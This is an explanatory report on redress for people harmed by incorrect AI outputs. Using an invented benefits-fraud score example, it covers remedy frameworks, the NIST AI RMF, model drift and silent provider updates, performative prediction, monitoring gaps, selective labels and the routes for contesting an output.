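# Redress for harm caused by incorrect AI outputs, and how risk frameworks can require it

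## What is redress for a wrong AI output, and what makes it actionable?

Redress for a wrong AI output means correcting the output and putting right the harm it caused. Organisations use AI systems to score benefit claims, sort job applicants, decide on loans and answer customers' questions, and some of the outputs are wrong. The people affected often have no contract with the company that built the system, and many do not know that AI was involved. Redress is *actionable* when such a person can in practice start the process, follow it and obtain the redress.

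In an invented example, Joan Hartley, a home carer, receives $900 a month in housing benefit. Her benefits agency uses software to give every claim a fraud-risk score from 0 to 100, and it suspends payment on any score above 80. A fault in the software's record matching adds another Joan Hartley's wages to her file. Her score is 91, so the agency suspends her benefit. Two months later she owes $1,800 in rent and $120 in late fees, and she is paying interest on a short-term loan. The company that built the software is the *provider*. The agency, which uses it in its own work, is the *deployer*. Joan is the *affected person* because the score is about her, even though she has never seen the software.

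The score, the suspension and the debt are separate problems, and the score costs the agency the least to fix. To correct it, someone has to take the stranger's wages out of Joan's file, run the software again and track down any copies of the old score in other offices. That may not restart her payments, because someone at the agency still has to lift the suspension. Lifting the suspension does not repay the $1,800 she missed, and repaying that does not cover her late fees and interest.

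Each of these can go wrong without the others. Suppose the software had matched Joan's records properly, and her score of 91 reflected a pattern associated with fraud across many thousands of claims. Joan's honesty would not prove the score wrong, because a risk score is a statement of probability. The fault would lie with the agency's rule of stopping payment on a score alone, and a request to correct the score would not help her. Now suppose instead that the records were mismatched, but a caseworker spots the stranger's wages in time and overrides the score. Joan has lost nothing, but the output is still wrong, and the next claimant may get a less attentive caseworker.

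### The forms redress takes

Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, describe redress as a range of measures for detriment that people or communities suffer "as a result of wrongdoing". They treat remedy, recourse and contestability as near-synonyms for it. The reference to wrongdoing fits AI outputs poorly, because even a careful provider can miss a matching error. Joan's rent is late whether or not anyone was careless, so it makes more sense for her claim to start from the wrong output than from somebody's fault. Pi and Proctor also borrow a distinction between restorative redress, which makes the victim whole, and retributive redress, which penalises the offender. A fine on the agency would be retributive and might well improve its behaviour, but it would not pay Joan's debts.

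The standard list of forms comes from human rights law, in the UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2006). The Assembly wrote it for victims of gross human rights violations and serious violations of the laws of war, so applying it to a housing benefit is an analogy, though Pi and Proctor use the same five forms for harm from AI:

- Restitution returns the person, as far as possible, to the situation before the harm. Joan's benefit resumes, the missing payments arrive and the fraud flag comes off her file. Had she lost her flat, restitution would include getting her back into it.
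- Compensation pays for damage that can be put in money. The Assembly includes lost opportunities, moral damage and the cost of legal or expert help. For Joan it means the late fees, the interest and the shifts she missed while queuing at the agency.
- Rehabilitation covers medical and psychological care and legal and social services, such as a debt adviser.
- Satisfaction sets the record straight. It includes ending a continuing violation, establishing the facts and apologising in a way that accepts responsibility. A letter telling Joan's landlord that the agency made the mistake would count.
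- Guarantees of non-repetition change the institution, here by repairing the matching code and ending automatic suspension.

The Assembly also asks that reparation be proportional to the gravity of the violation and the harm. Most wrong outputs will need only one or two of the five forms.

The list leaves open who must act when several companies contribute to one output. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) address this question for AI supply chains, the networks of outsourced models, data and tools that firms now use to build AI products. They sort responses to harm into four types. Recourse is a step by either the responsible party or the person harmed that stops the harm. Repair corrects the harm and aims to return the harmed party to their earlier state. Reparation compensates for the harm, and prevention keeps it from occurring.

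Much of this maps onto the older list. Repair is close to restitution, reparation to compensation and prevention to guarantees of non-repetition. The newer list gives halting the harm its own category, whereas the General Assembly places it under satisfaction. That makes sense for AI, because a faulty system keeps producing wrong outputs while people argue about the old ones. However, the newer list leaves out the apology. Hopkins and colleagues treat recognition of a harm as a precondition of redress, but accept that it need not come from the responsible party. An agency could therefore carry out all four responses without admitting to Joan that it had made a mistake.

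Their hypothetical example shows how redress can be blocked. A hospital uses a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model draws on electronic health records, which include doctors' notes transcribed by a second company's voice-to-text software. That company ships an update that improves its software overall but makes it worse at recognizing a few medical terms spoken in certain accents. The sepsis scores become unreliable in some hospitals, and staff respond more slowly to patients at high risk. The sepsis company loses contracts and may not know why, and the voice-to-text company may not know that it caused the problem. A hospital can get recourse by switching the sepsis model off. Repair requires either a fix from the voice-to-text company or a sepsis model that stays reliable when the notes contain errors. Patients can seek reparation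 only if someone traces the cause.

Hopkins and colleagues judge the prospects of redress by two tests. Consensus requires that the necessary parties agree to the remedy or are effectively compelled to. Achievability requires that the remedy is physically, technically and legally possible. A market structure that makes one test easier to meet can make the other harder. A single firm that owns the whole chain can repair a fault fairly easily, but it has little reason to admit one, and the hospital may be unable to drop one bad component from a bundle. If the firms are independent, the hospital can change its sepsis supplier, but this achieves little if the new model reads the same faulty notes. Joan's agency could be in a similar position, willing to fix the record matching but unable to because the provider owns the code.

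### Algorithmic recourse

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) defines *algorithmic recourse* as the class of problems about what a person should change to improve their outcome. This is what "recourse" usually means in machine learning, and it differs from redress. In the paper's example, a lender rejects a homeowner named Mario for a renovation loan because of its classification system's output. Mario could get a *contrastive explanation* of the rejection, which describes how the result would have differed if some of his details had been different. He could also get a *consequential recommendation*, which is a set of actions to take, such as paying down a credit card.

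*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) collects several definitions of recourse, including a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome "from a fixed model" and a broader one about reversing unfavourable decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies. The survey proposes that a person has recourse if they can understand an unfavourable situation and act to alleviate it.

Algorithmic recourse differs from redress because it assumes a "fixed model". It generally takes the system and its verdict as given and asks the person to change. That is reasonable for Mario if the lender judged his finances correctly, but it can't remedy Joan's problem, because the wages that raised her score are not hers. Advising her to earn less would treat the error as a fact about her. The explanation part of the technique could still help. If the agency told Joan that her score would have been 12 without the wages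 from a warehouse in another city, she would see at once what had gone wrong.

### What the AI RMF means by "actionable redress"

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *AI RMF 1.0*, its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023. In section 3.4, on accountability and transparency, NIST writes that transparency "is often necessary for actionable redress" when AI outputs are "incorrect or otherwise lead to negative impacts".

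The second half of the sentence also covers outputs that are accurate but still do harm. NIST counts predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs, so the sentence covers Joan's score and would also cover a suspension that the software imposed by itself. In the first half, NIST calls transparency "often necessary" but leaves open what else redress requires, and section 3.4 does not define the term. The sentence appears in the part of the framework that explains risk and trustworthiness, not in the second part, which sets out categories and subcategories of practice.

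As an example of transparency, the next sentence in section 3.4 describes how "a human operator or user" learns that the system has caused, or may have caused, an adverse outcome. Joan is neither, so an agency could follow the example by showing an alert on the caseworker's screen and still leave her uninformed. Elsewhere in the section, NIST mentions making information available to individuals who interact with a system, even unknowingly, and a generous reader could include her there. NIST also tells organisations to weigh the resources that transparency requires and the need to protect proprietary information, which a reluctant provider could cite as reasons to disclose less.

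The text of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) may change, since a notice on the web edition says a revision is in progress. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, but did not list redress.

### Seven conditions

NIST doesn't define the term, so its meaning has to come from other sources. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) separates the substance of a remedy, such as restitution or compensation, from the procedure for getting one. For the procedure, human rights practice and research on AI harms point to seven conditions: notice, reasons, a reachable route, a reviewer with power and information, a deadline, a remedy, and a path back into the system.

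People need notice before they can seek redress, and they often do not get it. Pi and Proctor cite Pittsburgh, which began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017. The public learned of it only in October 2018, from a paper by university researchers, and so could not have complained about its outputs for twenty months. Joan notices that her money has stopped, but she also needs to know that it stopped because of a score, or she may spend weeks disputing the wrong thing.

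Reasons tell Joan what to dispute, so they have to be the actual ones. Hopkins and colleagues warn that an automated loan denial might not present the feature that led to the rejection. The notice "Your claim has been selected for review" includes no reason at all. If it named the employer and the wages, Joan could settle the matter with one payslip.

A route to redress is reachable if the people who need it can use it. The United Nations lists the usual obstacles as lack of awareness, language, literacy, cost, physical location and fear of reprisal. Supply chains add another obstacle because each company can send the complainant to the next. Joan should be able to complain to the agency, which she knows, and leave the agency to pursue the provider.

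The person reviewing a disputed score needs the authority to override it and access to the data behind it, because a reviewer who sees only the score cannot check whether it is right. The UN holds that a company cannot legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide its outcome alone, so when a dispute needs a ruling, an independent third party should give it.

Deadlines matter because the harm grows until the error is corrected. Joan has to pay a late fee if the agency takes two weeks, but if it takes eight months she may have lost her flat, which no later payment can fully reverse. The remedy also has to match the harm. If a reviewer can restore future payments but cannot order back-payment or cover the late fees, Joan is left worse off than before the error.

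The last condition is that her corrected case then reaches the people who maintain the system. This does little for Joan, who already has her money, but the same fault has probably mixed up other people who share a name. A run of similar appeals may also be early evidence of drift, the loss of accuracy that can follow when data or circumstances change after launch.

Redress depends on completing all six steps from notice to remedy, so modest losses at each step compound. For illustration, if one in five of the remaining people dropped out at each step, about 26 in 100 would obtain redress. An organisation can therefore have a decent procedure at every stage and still compensate few of the people it harmed.

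### Comparison with Principle 31

The closest established benchmark is Principle 31 of the Guiding Principles, which sets eight criteria for complaint procedures outside the courts. Seven apply to both public and private procedures, and the eighth, dialogue, applies to those that companies help to run. The United Nations wrote the criteria for harm connected with business, so they apply directly to the software company and by extension to Joan's agency.

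| Condition | Nearest criterion in Principle 31 | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Accessible | People must know the complaint route exists; nothing about knowing that an AI system scored them |
| Reasons | Equitable | Reasonable access to information and advice for the complaint; no express duty to explain the original decision |
| Reachable route | Accessible | Close, including help for people who face barriers |
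| Reviewer with power and information | Legitimate | Trust and accountability for fair conduct; no stated power to change the outcome |
| Deadline | Predictable | An indicative time frame for each stage, which is softer |
| Remedy | Predictable, rights-compatible | Clarity about possible outcomes, which must accord with human rights; no minimum remedy |
| Path back into the system | Source of continuous learning | Close |

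The gaps at the top of the table arise because Principle 31 starts with a person who has a grievance, and someone harmed by a score she never saw may not know she has one. Principle 31 is stronger on how the complaint procedure is designed and reported on. It calls for companies to consult the groups who will use the procedure about its design, and for enough public information about its performance to build confidence in it. Neither requirement follows from the seven conditions, and both would help an outsider judge whether a procedure works or exists only for show.

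The Guiding Principles set criteria for grievance mechanisms but do not explain what amounts to an effective remedy, as the United Nations itself observed in a later report on the subject. The evidence behind the criteria is also fairly thin. They grew out of five pilot projects, which Shift's *Piloting principles for effective company stakeholders grievance mechanisms* (2011) describes. Five pilots can show what a sensible procedure looks like, but not how often it fully remedies the harm. In a report to its Human Rights Council, the United Nations has since found that few mechanisms outside the state were fulfilling their intended role.

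## Why does an AI system that worked at launch start to go wrong?

An AI system can pass its tests, work well for a year and then produce more and more wrong outputs. This can happen because the world has changed around the system or because the provider has changed the system itself. NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the playbook that accompanies the AI RMF, links such drift to a higher likelihood of harm.

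The cause matters for redress because it helps identify who else received a wrong output. If the record-matching fault at Joan Hartley's agency dates from launch, the agency may have years of scores to check, but if an update introduced it last March, the agency can start checking from that date.

### Three kinds of change in the data

A predictive model learns a link between inputs, *x*, and an outcome, *y*. At Joan's agency, *x* is what a claim contains, such as wages, rent and household size, and *y* is whether the claim is fraudulent. P(x) describes how common each set of details is among claimants. P(y) is the share of all claims that are fraudulent, known as the base rate. P(y|x) is the chance that a claim with particular details is fraudulent. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a 2021 guide for radiologists, sorts drift by which of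 these has moved:

- *Covariate shift* is a change in P(x). A large warehouse opens nearby, and many claimants now have wages that vary from week to week. If few such people were in the training data, their scores are little better than guesses.
- *Prior probability shift* is a change in P(y). Fraud becomes rarer or more common, much as an epidemic makes a disease more common among a hospital's patients.
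- *Concept drift* is a change in P(y|x). The government raises the amount that claimants may earn, so a wage that used to point to fraud is now lawful.

These changes overlap because the base rate, P(y), is the average of P(y|x) across all claimants, so it can change only if the mix of claimants or P(y|x) itself has changed. In the textbook case of a prior shift, fraudulent and honest claims each look the way they always did, but their proportions change. By Bayes' rule, the chance that any given claim is fraudulent then changes too, and the old scores no longer match it.

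An invented example shows how much a change in the fraud rate can matter. An agency uses a model that catches 90% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. It runs the model on 100,000 people, first when 10% of claims are fraudulent and again when 2% are.

| | 10% fraud | 2% fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Correct flags | 9,000 | 1,800 |
| Wrong flags | 4,500 | 4,900 |
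| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 73% |
| Share of all claims sorted correctly | 94.5% | 94.9% |

The model is the same in both columns, and its overall accuracy rises slightly. The number of honest people flagged grows by only 400. But once the base rate falls below about 5.3%, most flagged people are honest, so suspending people on a flag alone is wrong more often than it is right. The total number of flags also falls, from 13,500 to 6,700, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement.

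### When the provider changes the system

Many deployers of language models rent them from a provider over the internet and never hold a copy. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience and that the provider does not disclose. The provider might retrain the model, rewrite the hidden instructions sent with every question, adjust a safety filter or route some questions to another model.

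Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated version names, but only two publish a central list showing which dated version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several versions since May 2024. None of the nine gives outsiders enough information to confirm that the model they are using is the one in the published safety tests. One person scored the companies from public documents and a second checked the evidence, so individual scores could be off by a point or two. The finding that outsiders can't confirm which model was tested is more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples.

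Several studies have detected changes of this kind from outside. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an early one, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. When they asked the same version twice, the answers disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. A difference between versions has to exceed that background noise to count as drift.

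*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports a larger swing. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in long test conversations. In October, the ratio had reversed under the same model name. Different teams ran the two rounds, which could explain some of the change, but differences in method are unlikely to explain all of it because ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times.

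A model may change even when its dated version name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used a dated version of GPT-4o to judge the outputs of other AI agents. Eight runs in May 2026 showed a strong effect, and eight identical runs in June showed none. The researchers attribute this to an unannounced update. That is plausible, but a result of exactly zero in every June run could also mean the test equipment was faulty. The researchers stress that this is a single case.

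This kind of drift is uneven. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) followed several chatbots daily for a month and found most fairly stable. The exception was Mistral, whose answers shifted mainly because of one system change mid-month. A sudden change is easier to deal with in redress than a gradual one, provided somebody records the date.

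According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a provider's updates can make a deployer's product less accurate, cause it to refuse requests that used to work, or change its output to a format that other software cannot read. The paper recommends automatic tests that block an update until it passes. This helps only if the provider lets the deployer stay on the old version in the meantime. The EU's AI Act requires monitoring after launch, but Abraham and Bucknall find that current frameworks often leave unclear which changes require a provider to disclose or re-test.

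### The same system in a different setting

A system can also do badly because an organisation uses it somewhere unlike the place where the provider tested it. A well-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the health records supplier Epic Systems released in 2018 and hundreds of US hospitals adopted. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, was 0.63. Guessing gives 0.5, and Epic had reported a result substantially better than 0.63.

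Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, according to a summary of the study by NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood research institute. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It raised alerts on 18% of stays, and these figures imply that only about one alert in eight was correct.

Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. A researcher on the study said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Nobody had shown that the model ever worked well in Michigan, so this was not strictly drift over time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results across outside studies ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is fairly good.

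Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned it on local data. It beat the original at every site, with AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. But the alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a Michigan hospital that copied Emory's threshold would have caught fewer cases. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of alerts were false, depending on the site. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

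### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that judges a loan applicant to be at high risk of default and therefore charges her a high interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely. The paper calls a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it predicts. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely. For example, a forecast of crime in one district brings patrols that may deter the crime, so the forecast looks wrong. People who learn how a score works may also change their behaviour to get a better one, which the paper treats as a special case of performative prediction.

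In standard machine learning, a developer looks for the model settings, θ, that give the smallest error on a fixed population, D. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the population that results once people act on a model with those settings. Launching the model changes the data that the deployer will later use to judge it, which looks to the deployer like ordinary drift. Deployers usually respond by retraining on newer data, which changes the population again.

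The following example adds a lender and numbers to one of theirs. Without any model, 70% of borrowers in a high-risk group would default. The lender charges more interest to borrowers with higher risk scores, which adds a quarter of a percentage point to their real risk for every point their score is above 50%. The first model predicts 70%, which is correct until the lender acts on it and defaults rise to 75%. The lender retrains the model, which now predicts 75%, and defaults rise to 76.25%. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate both settle at about 76.7%.

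Perdomo and colleagues call this resting point *performative stability*. Predicted and actual default rates agree, so an accuracy check would show no problem, even though these borrowers default more often than they would have without the model. A low-risk group that started at 30% benefits by the same amount. The settings with the smallest average squared error are even worse for the high-risk group, predicting a default rate of 90% and producing one of 80%. Their error is smallest because they make outcomes more uniform and so easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining reaches a stable point when the error measure is well behaved and the population reacts only mildly to changes in the model, and that it can fail to do so otherwise.

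*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) holds that every prediction about people has performative effects. That seems too strong, since a score that nobody acts on changes nothing, but it is a sensible starting assumption when a score can stop someone's rent money.

### How often systems get worse

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. They trained each model on one year of data and measured its error at later dates, using 20,000 simulated launches with random start dates. They deliberately chose data without sudden breaks and models that predicted well at the start, but 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset still got worse with age.

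The pattern was often hard to predict. One neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated abruptly, while a simpler model on the same data stayed accurate throughout. In other cases the typical error barely changed but the spread of errors widened, so the average hid a growing number of bad predictions. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 review, cautions that the 91% figure counts combinations in an experiment and does not estimate how many working tools will degrade. None of the datasets involved deciding what a person was entitled to.

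A more recent study, *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), tracked four clinical AI systems in use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time.

| System | AUROC before launch | AUROC from month 6 | Calibration slope before launch | Calibration slope from month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: patient deterioration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
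| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| D: outcome risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration is the match between stated risks and what happens. If 100 patients each have a stated risk of 30%, about 30 should have the outcome. The ideal calibration slope is 1, and a lower slope means that the stated risks are too extreme. Calibration usually failed first. In System A's first six months, its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients, fell by only 0.01, while its calibration slope fell to 0.88. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have seen almost no change. Where a fixed cut-off triggers action, as a score of 80 does at Joan's agency, poor calibration changes who reaches the cut-off.

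Kopanitsa also found that the decline was much more strongly associated with missing inputs and late data than with changes in patient demographics. In these cases, the system calculated a score while lab results were still pending or before staff had entered a patient's vital signs. The study covers one organisation and shows only associations, but it suggests that a benefits agency should watch its data feeds at least as closely as changes in its claimant population.

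### How organisations look for drift

The quickest checks use information that is available immediately. An agency can use statistical tests to compare this month's claims and scores with those at launch, and it can count missing fields. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 study, describes several such methods in medicine, including control charts that add up small deviations until the total crosses a limit. These checks can detect change, but they can't establish whether the outputs are wrong. Vela and colleagues found models that stayed accurate while their data drifted and others that failed on steady data.

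A direct test compares predictions with actual outcomes, which specialists call labels, but labels take time to arrive. In Kopanitsa's study, they took one to three days for patient deterioration and two to eight weeks for diagnoses, and the systems kept producing scores in the meantime.

Audits are slower and more expensive, but they can find errors nobody has complained about. Staff take a random sample of cases, including ones the system did not flag, and investigate each one fully. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance, and finding the cause of a decline before retraining. Finding the cause first matters because, in the lending example, automatic retraining would have restored the model's apparent accuracy and left borrowers worse off.

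### Outcomes that nobody observes

Labels are often missing for the people a system has harmed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a small-loans company that wanted to compare software with its human loan officers. When the two disagreed, repayment records showed who was right only if the officer had approved the loan, because a refused applicant had no loan to repay. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. *The Selective Labels Problem*, the 2017 paper that named it, gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that person.

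A lender that judges its system by loan losses will miss the applicants it wrongly refuses. A bad loan loses the lender money and appears in its accounts, but a wrongful refusal mostly harms the applicant, and the lender never sees the error. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds the same problem well beyond criminal justice, especially in decisions that screen people in or out.

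A randomised trial recovers some of the missing information. D'Amour reviews a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which some officers receive AI advice and others do not. The trial can measure how much the advice changes the officers' error rate. It can give only a range for the error rate of the software acting alone, and that range widens with the number of applicants whom the officers refused but the software would have accepted.

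Benefit fraud is easier in one respect, because an investigator can usually establish whether a claim was honest, but agencies may not investigate. If Joan gives up after her suspension and nobody checks her claim, her file still contains a fraud flag and no finding that it was wrong. If the agency then treats unchallenged suspensions as confirmed fraud when it retrains the model, her case will count as evidence against the next person with a common name.

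### What practitioners say is missing

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected the problems that practitioners face. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside experts and one with 157 attendees, and reviewed 87 papers. Their findings record what people in the field think and do not measure how common each problem is. The publication focuses on generative AI, although NIST considers the ideas relevant to other systems. It sorts monitoring into six categories, which the table applies to Joan's agency.

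| Category | What it covers | Example at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of flags that prove wrong on investigation |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Wage records that arrive late |
| Human factors | Quality and transparency for people | How often caseworkers override a score |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Fraudsters who learn to stay under 80 |
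| Compliance | Laws, standards and guidelines | Suspensions that break benefit rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people's lives | Rent arrears among suspended claimants |

Participants reported trouble at almost every step of drift detection. Some were unsure whether anyone had set a performance baseline, without which a decline is hard to prove. Others had no reliable correct answers to compare with the outputs, or did not know how to tell when a model had become outdated. One participant warned that people ignore automatic feedback requests unless they are unhappy, which would make even a careful survey a poor guide to the error rate. People affected by a system may also leave problems unreported because reporting is too much work or they do not know they can.

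Two of the attendees' open questions bear directly on redress: who is responsible for remediating incidents, and who can act if monitoring finds something. An agency could run all six kinds of monitoring without making anyone responsible for repaying Joan.

### Harm while accuracy holds

An AI system can start to cause harm without becoming less accurate. Suppose a company sells landlords a score that predicts late rent, and its accuracy stays constant for years. When one landlord uses it, a tenant with a poor score can rent elsewhere. If every large landlord in the city uses it, they all reject the same tenants, and some of those tenants lose their homes. A right to have wrong scores corrected would not help them, because no individual score is wrong.

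*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) calls accuracy a paradoxical notion when a prediction triggers an action that changes the outcome. For example, if a hospital correctly identifies a patient in danger and treatment saves her, it will record the warning as a false alarm. Deployers of such systems have to decide which outcomes they want and measure those as well as accuracy.

Unexpected social effects are also difficult to log. Rao and colleagues note that harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any one of them. A benefits system that delays each payment by two days might cause no incident worth reporting but still increase late fees across a district. To detect this, the agency would have to compare arrears before and after launch, or compare them with arrears in a district that does not use the system.

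### Why one proven error is evidence about other cases

Drift causes correlated errors because the fault that affects Joan's file also affects everyone whose data resemble hers. By contrast, the agency can infer little about other caseworkers' files from one caseworker's mistake on hers.

This example uses invented figures to show how strong the evidence can be. The agency thinks there is a 5% chance that a recent update broke its record matching. If it did, 30% of flags are based on a stranger's wages; if it didn't, 1% are. A reviewer picks one flag at random and finds that it is based on a stranger's wages. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the update broke the matching rises from 5% to 61%, and the chance that the next random flag has the same fault rises from about 2.5% to 19%. If that flag has the fault too, the probability that the update broke the matching rises to 98%.

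A successful appeal is weaker evidence than a random check, because people with mixed-up records have more reason to appeal than people who committed fraud, but it is still a good reason to check a random sample of similar cases. In the base-rate example, the model wrongly flags thousands of people even when it works as designed, so one wrong flag shows nothing new. But if a sample shows that 73% of flags are wrong, the agency has grounds to stop suspending people on a flag alone and to reopen existing suspensions, whether or not anyone complained.

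Such a lookback review needs a list of the people affected, which the agency can draw up only if it kept each score with its date, its inputs and the version of the system that produced it. If the provider updated the system without telling the agency, the agency may not know when the fault began and would have to check scores back to the last date on which it can show that the system worked.

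## How does a person contest a wrong output, and how often does it work?

An organisation that does not check its past outputs learns that one was wrong only if someone complains. Pi and Proctor divide a complaint into four steps: starting it, choosing a route, gathering evidence, and receiving and responding to a decision. The steps often overlap, because new evidence can make a different route look better.

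### One complaint from start to finish

Joan Hartley's complaint starts when she realizes that her rent money is missing because of a decision somebody could change. That connection is harder to make when the harm looks like ordinary bad luck. Pi and Proctor describe the tutoring company iTutorGroup, whose hiring software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. Each applicant saw only their own rejection, and the pattern was visible only when all the rejections were viewed together.

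Joan must then choose whether to complain to the agency or go to an ombudsman, a regulator or a court. People usually try the organisation first, which means relying on the goodwill of whoever made the mistake. When an Instagram user described a troubling exchange with Tessa, a wellness chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, the association's vice-president for communications accused the user of lying, but retracted the accusation after other users objected.

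As evidence, Joan needs her payslips and the wage records behind her score, but the agency holds those records. Her payslips show only what one employer paid her, so a sceptical reviewer might conclude that the extra wages on her file come from a second job. Teachers in Houston had a similar problem with software that rated their performance. The developer, the SAS Institute, treated its algorithm as a trade secret, so teachers who believed their ratings were unfair could not check them and had to sue, which they did successfully.

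Pi and Proctor cite Ploug and Holm's research on what patients need to know to contest an AI diagnosis: what data the system used, how it may be biased, how well it performs, and how the system and the staff divided the work. Joan could win her case knowing only what data the system used. A claimant whose records were correct but whose score was still too high would probably need all four.

The last step is the agency's decision. If the agency repays only the missed benefit, Joan has to choose whether to file a second complaint over her late fees and interest. A complaint can't recover every loss. When UK exam boards replaced an algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments, the students got better grades but not the opportunities they had lost in the meantime.

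### Which route to take

Pi and Proctor compare the routes in general terms and do not measure their cost or speed, so the table is only a rough guide.

| Route | Cost to the person | Speed | Power to provide a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint | Usually none | Potentially days | Can correct the output and pay at once, if the organisation agrees |
| Ombudsman | None or low | Usually faster than a court | Ranges from a recommendation to a binding order |
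| Regulator | None or low | Slow if it has to investigate | Can order changes, impose fines and sometimes obtain refunds, but chooses its cases |
| Court | High | Months or years | Broadest, including damages and orders to stop a practice |

The names of these bodies do not always show what powers they have. In 2020, Finland's National Bureau of Investigation used Clearview AI's facial recognition software to look for possible victims of child sexual abuse, without proper privacy safeguards. The country's data protection ombudsman ordered the police to notify the people affected and to have Clearview erase their data. Many ombudsmen could only have recommended this, but the Finnish one is also a regulator.

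A regulator is most useful when a company has harmed many people by small amounts. The US Federal Trade Commission can sue the company and divide any money it recovers among customers who might not have found it worthwhile to sue alone, but it has no duty to take up any one person's case.

In court, Joan would have to show a concrete injury, prove that the score caused it and ask for a remedy the court can order. The injury would be easy to prove, but proving the cause could require an expert to examine the provider's software, which might cost more than the roughly $2,000 she has lost. Her best plan is to complain to the agency and then go to an ombudsman, unless she can join a group claim.

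### How the rules of an appeal affect its result

The burden of proof determines who loses when evidence is missing. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users take disputes about social media moderation to certified out-of-court bodies. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from one of them, User Rights in Berlin. In disputes over restricted content that the platform was expected to supply, User Rights decided 66% of cases on the basis of missing information, nearly all in the user's favour. If the burden of proof had been on those users, they would have lost. Joan's agency could likewise require her to prove that the warehouse wages are not hers, or it could take on the burden of proving that they are.

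The agency also has to decide whether to keep paying people while it considers their appeals. In the earlier base-rate example, when 2% of claims were fraudulent, the model flagged 4,900 honest people and 1,800 fraudulent ones. Suppose each of them receives $900 a month, appeals, and waits two months for a decision. Suspending payments would withhold $8.8 million from honest people, while continuing them would pay $3.2 million to fraudulent claimants, some of which the agency could recover. When 10% of claims were fraudulent, the amounts would be $8.1 million and $16.2 million. The case for suspending payments is therefore much stronger when fraud is common, although these sums leave out the late fees and evictions that honest people may suffer.

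Seeing an AI system's output can sway a reviewer's decision. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists breast scans to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A reviewer who starts with Joan's score of 91 may be similarly inclined to believe it. The agency could ask reviewers to assess the claim and record a conclusion before they see the score.

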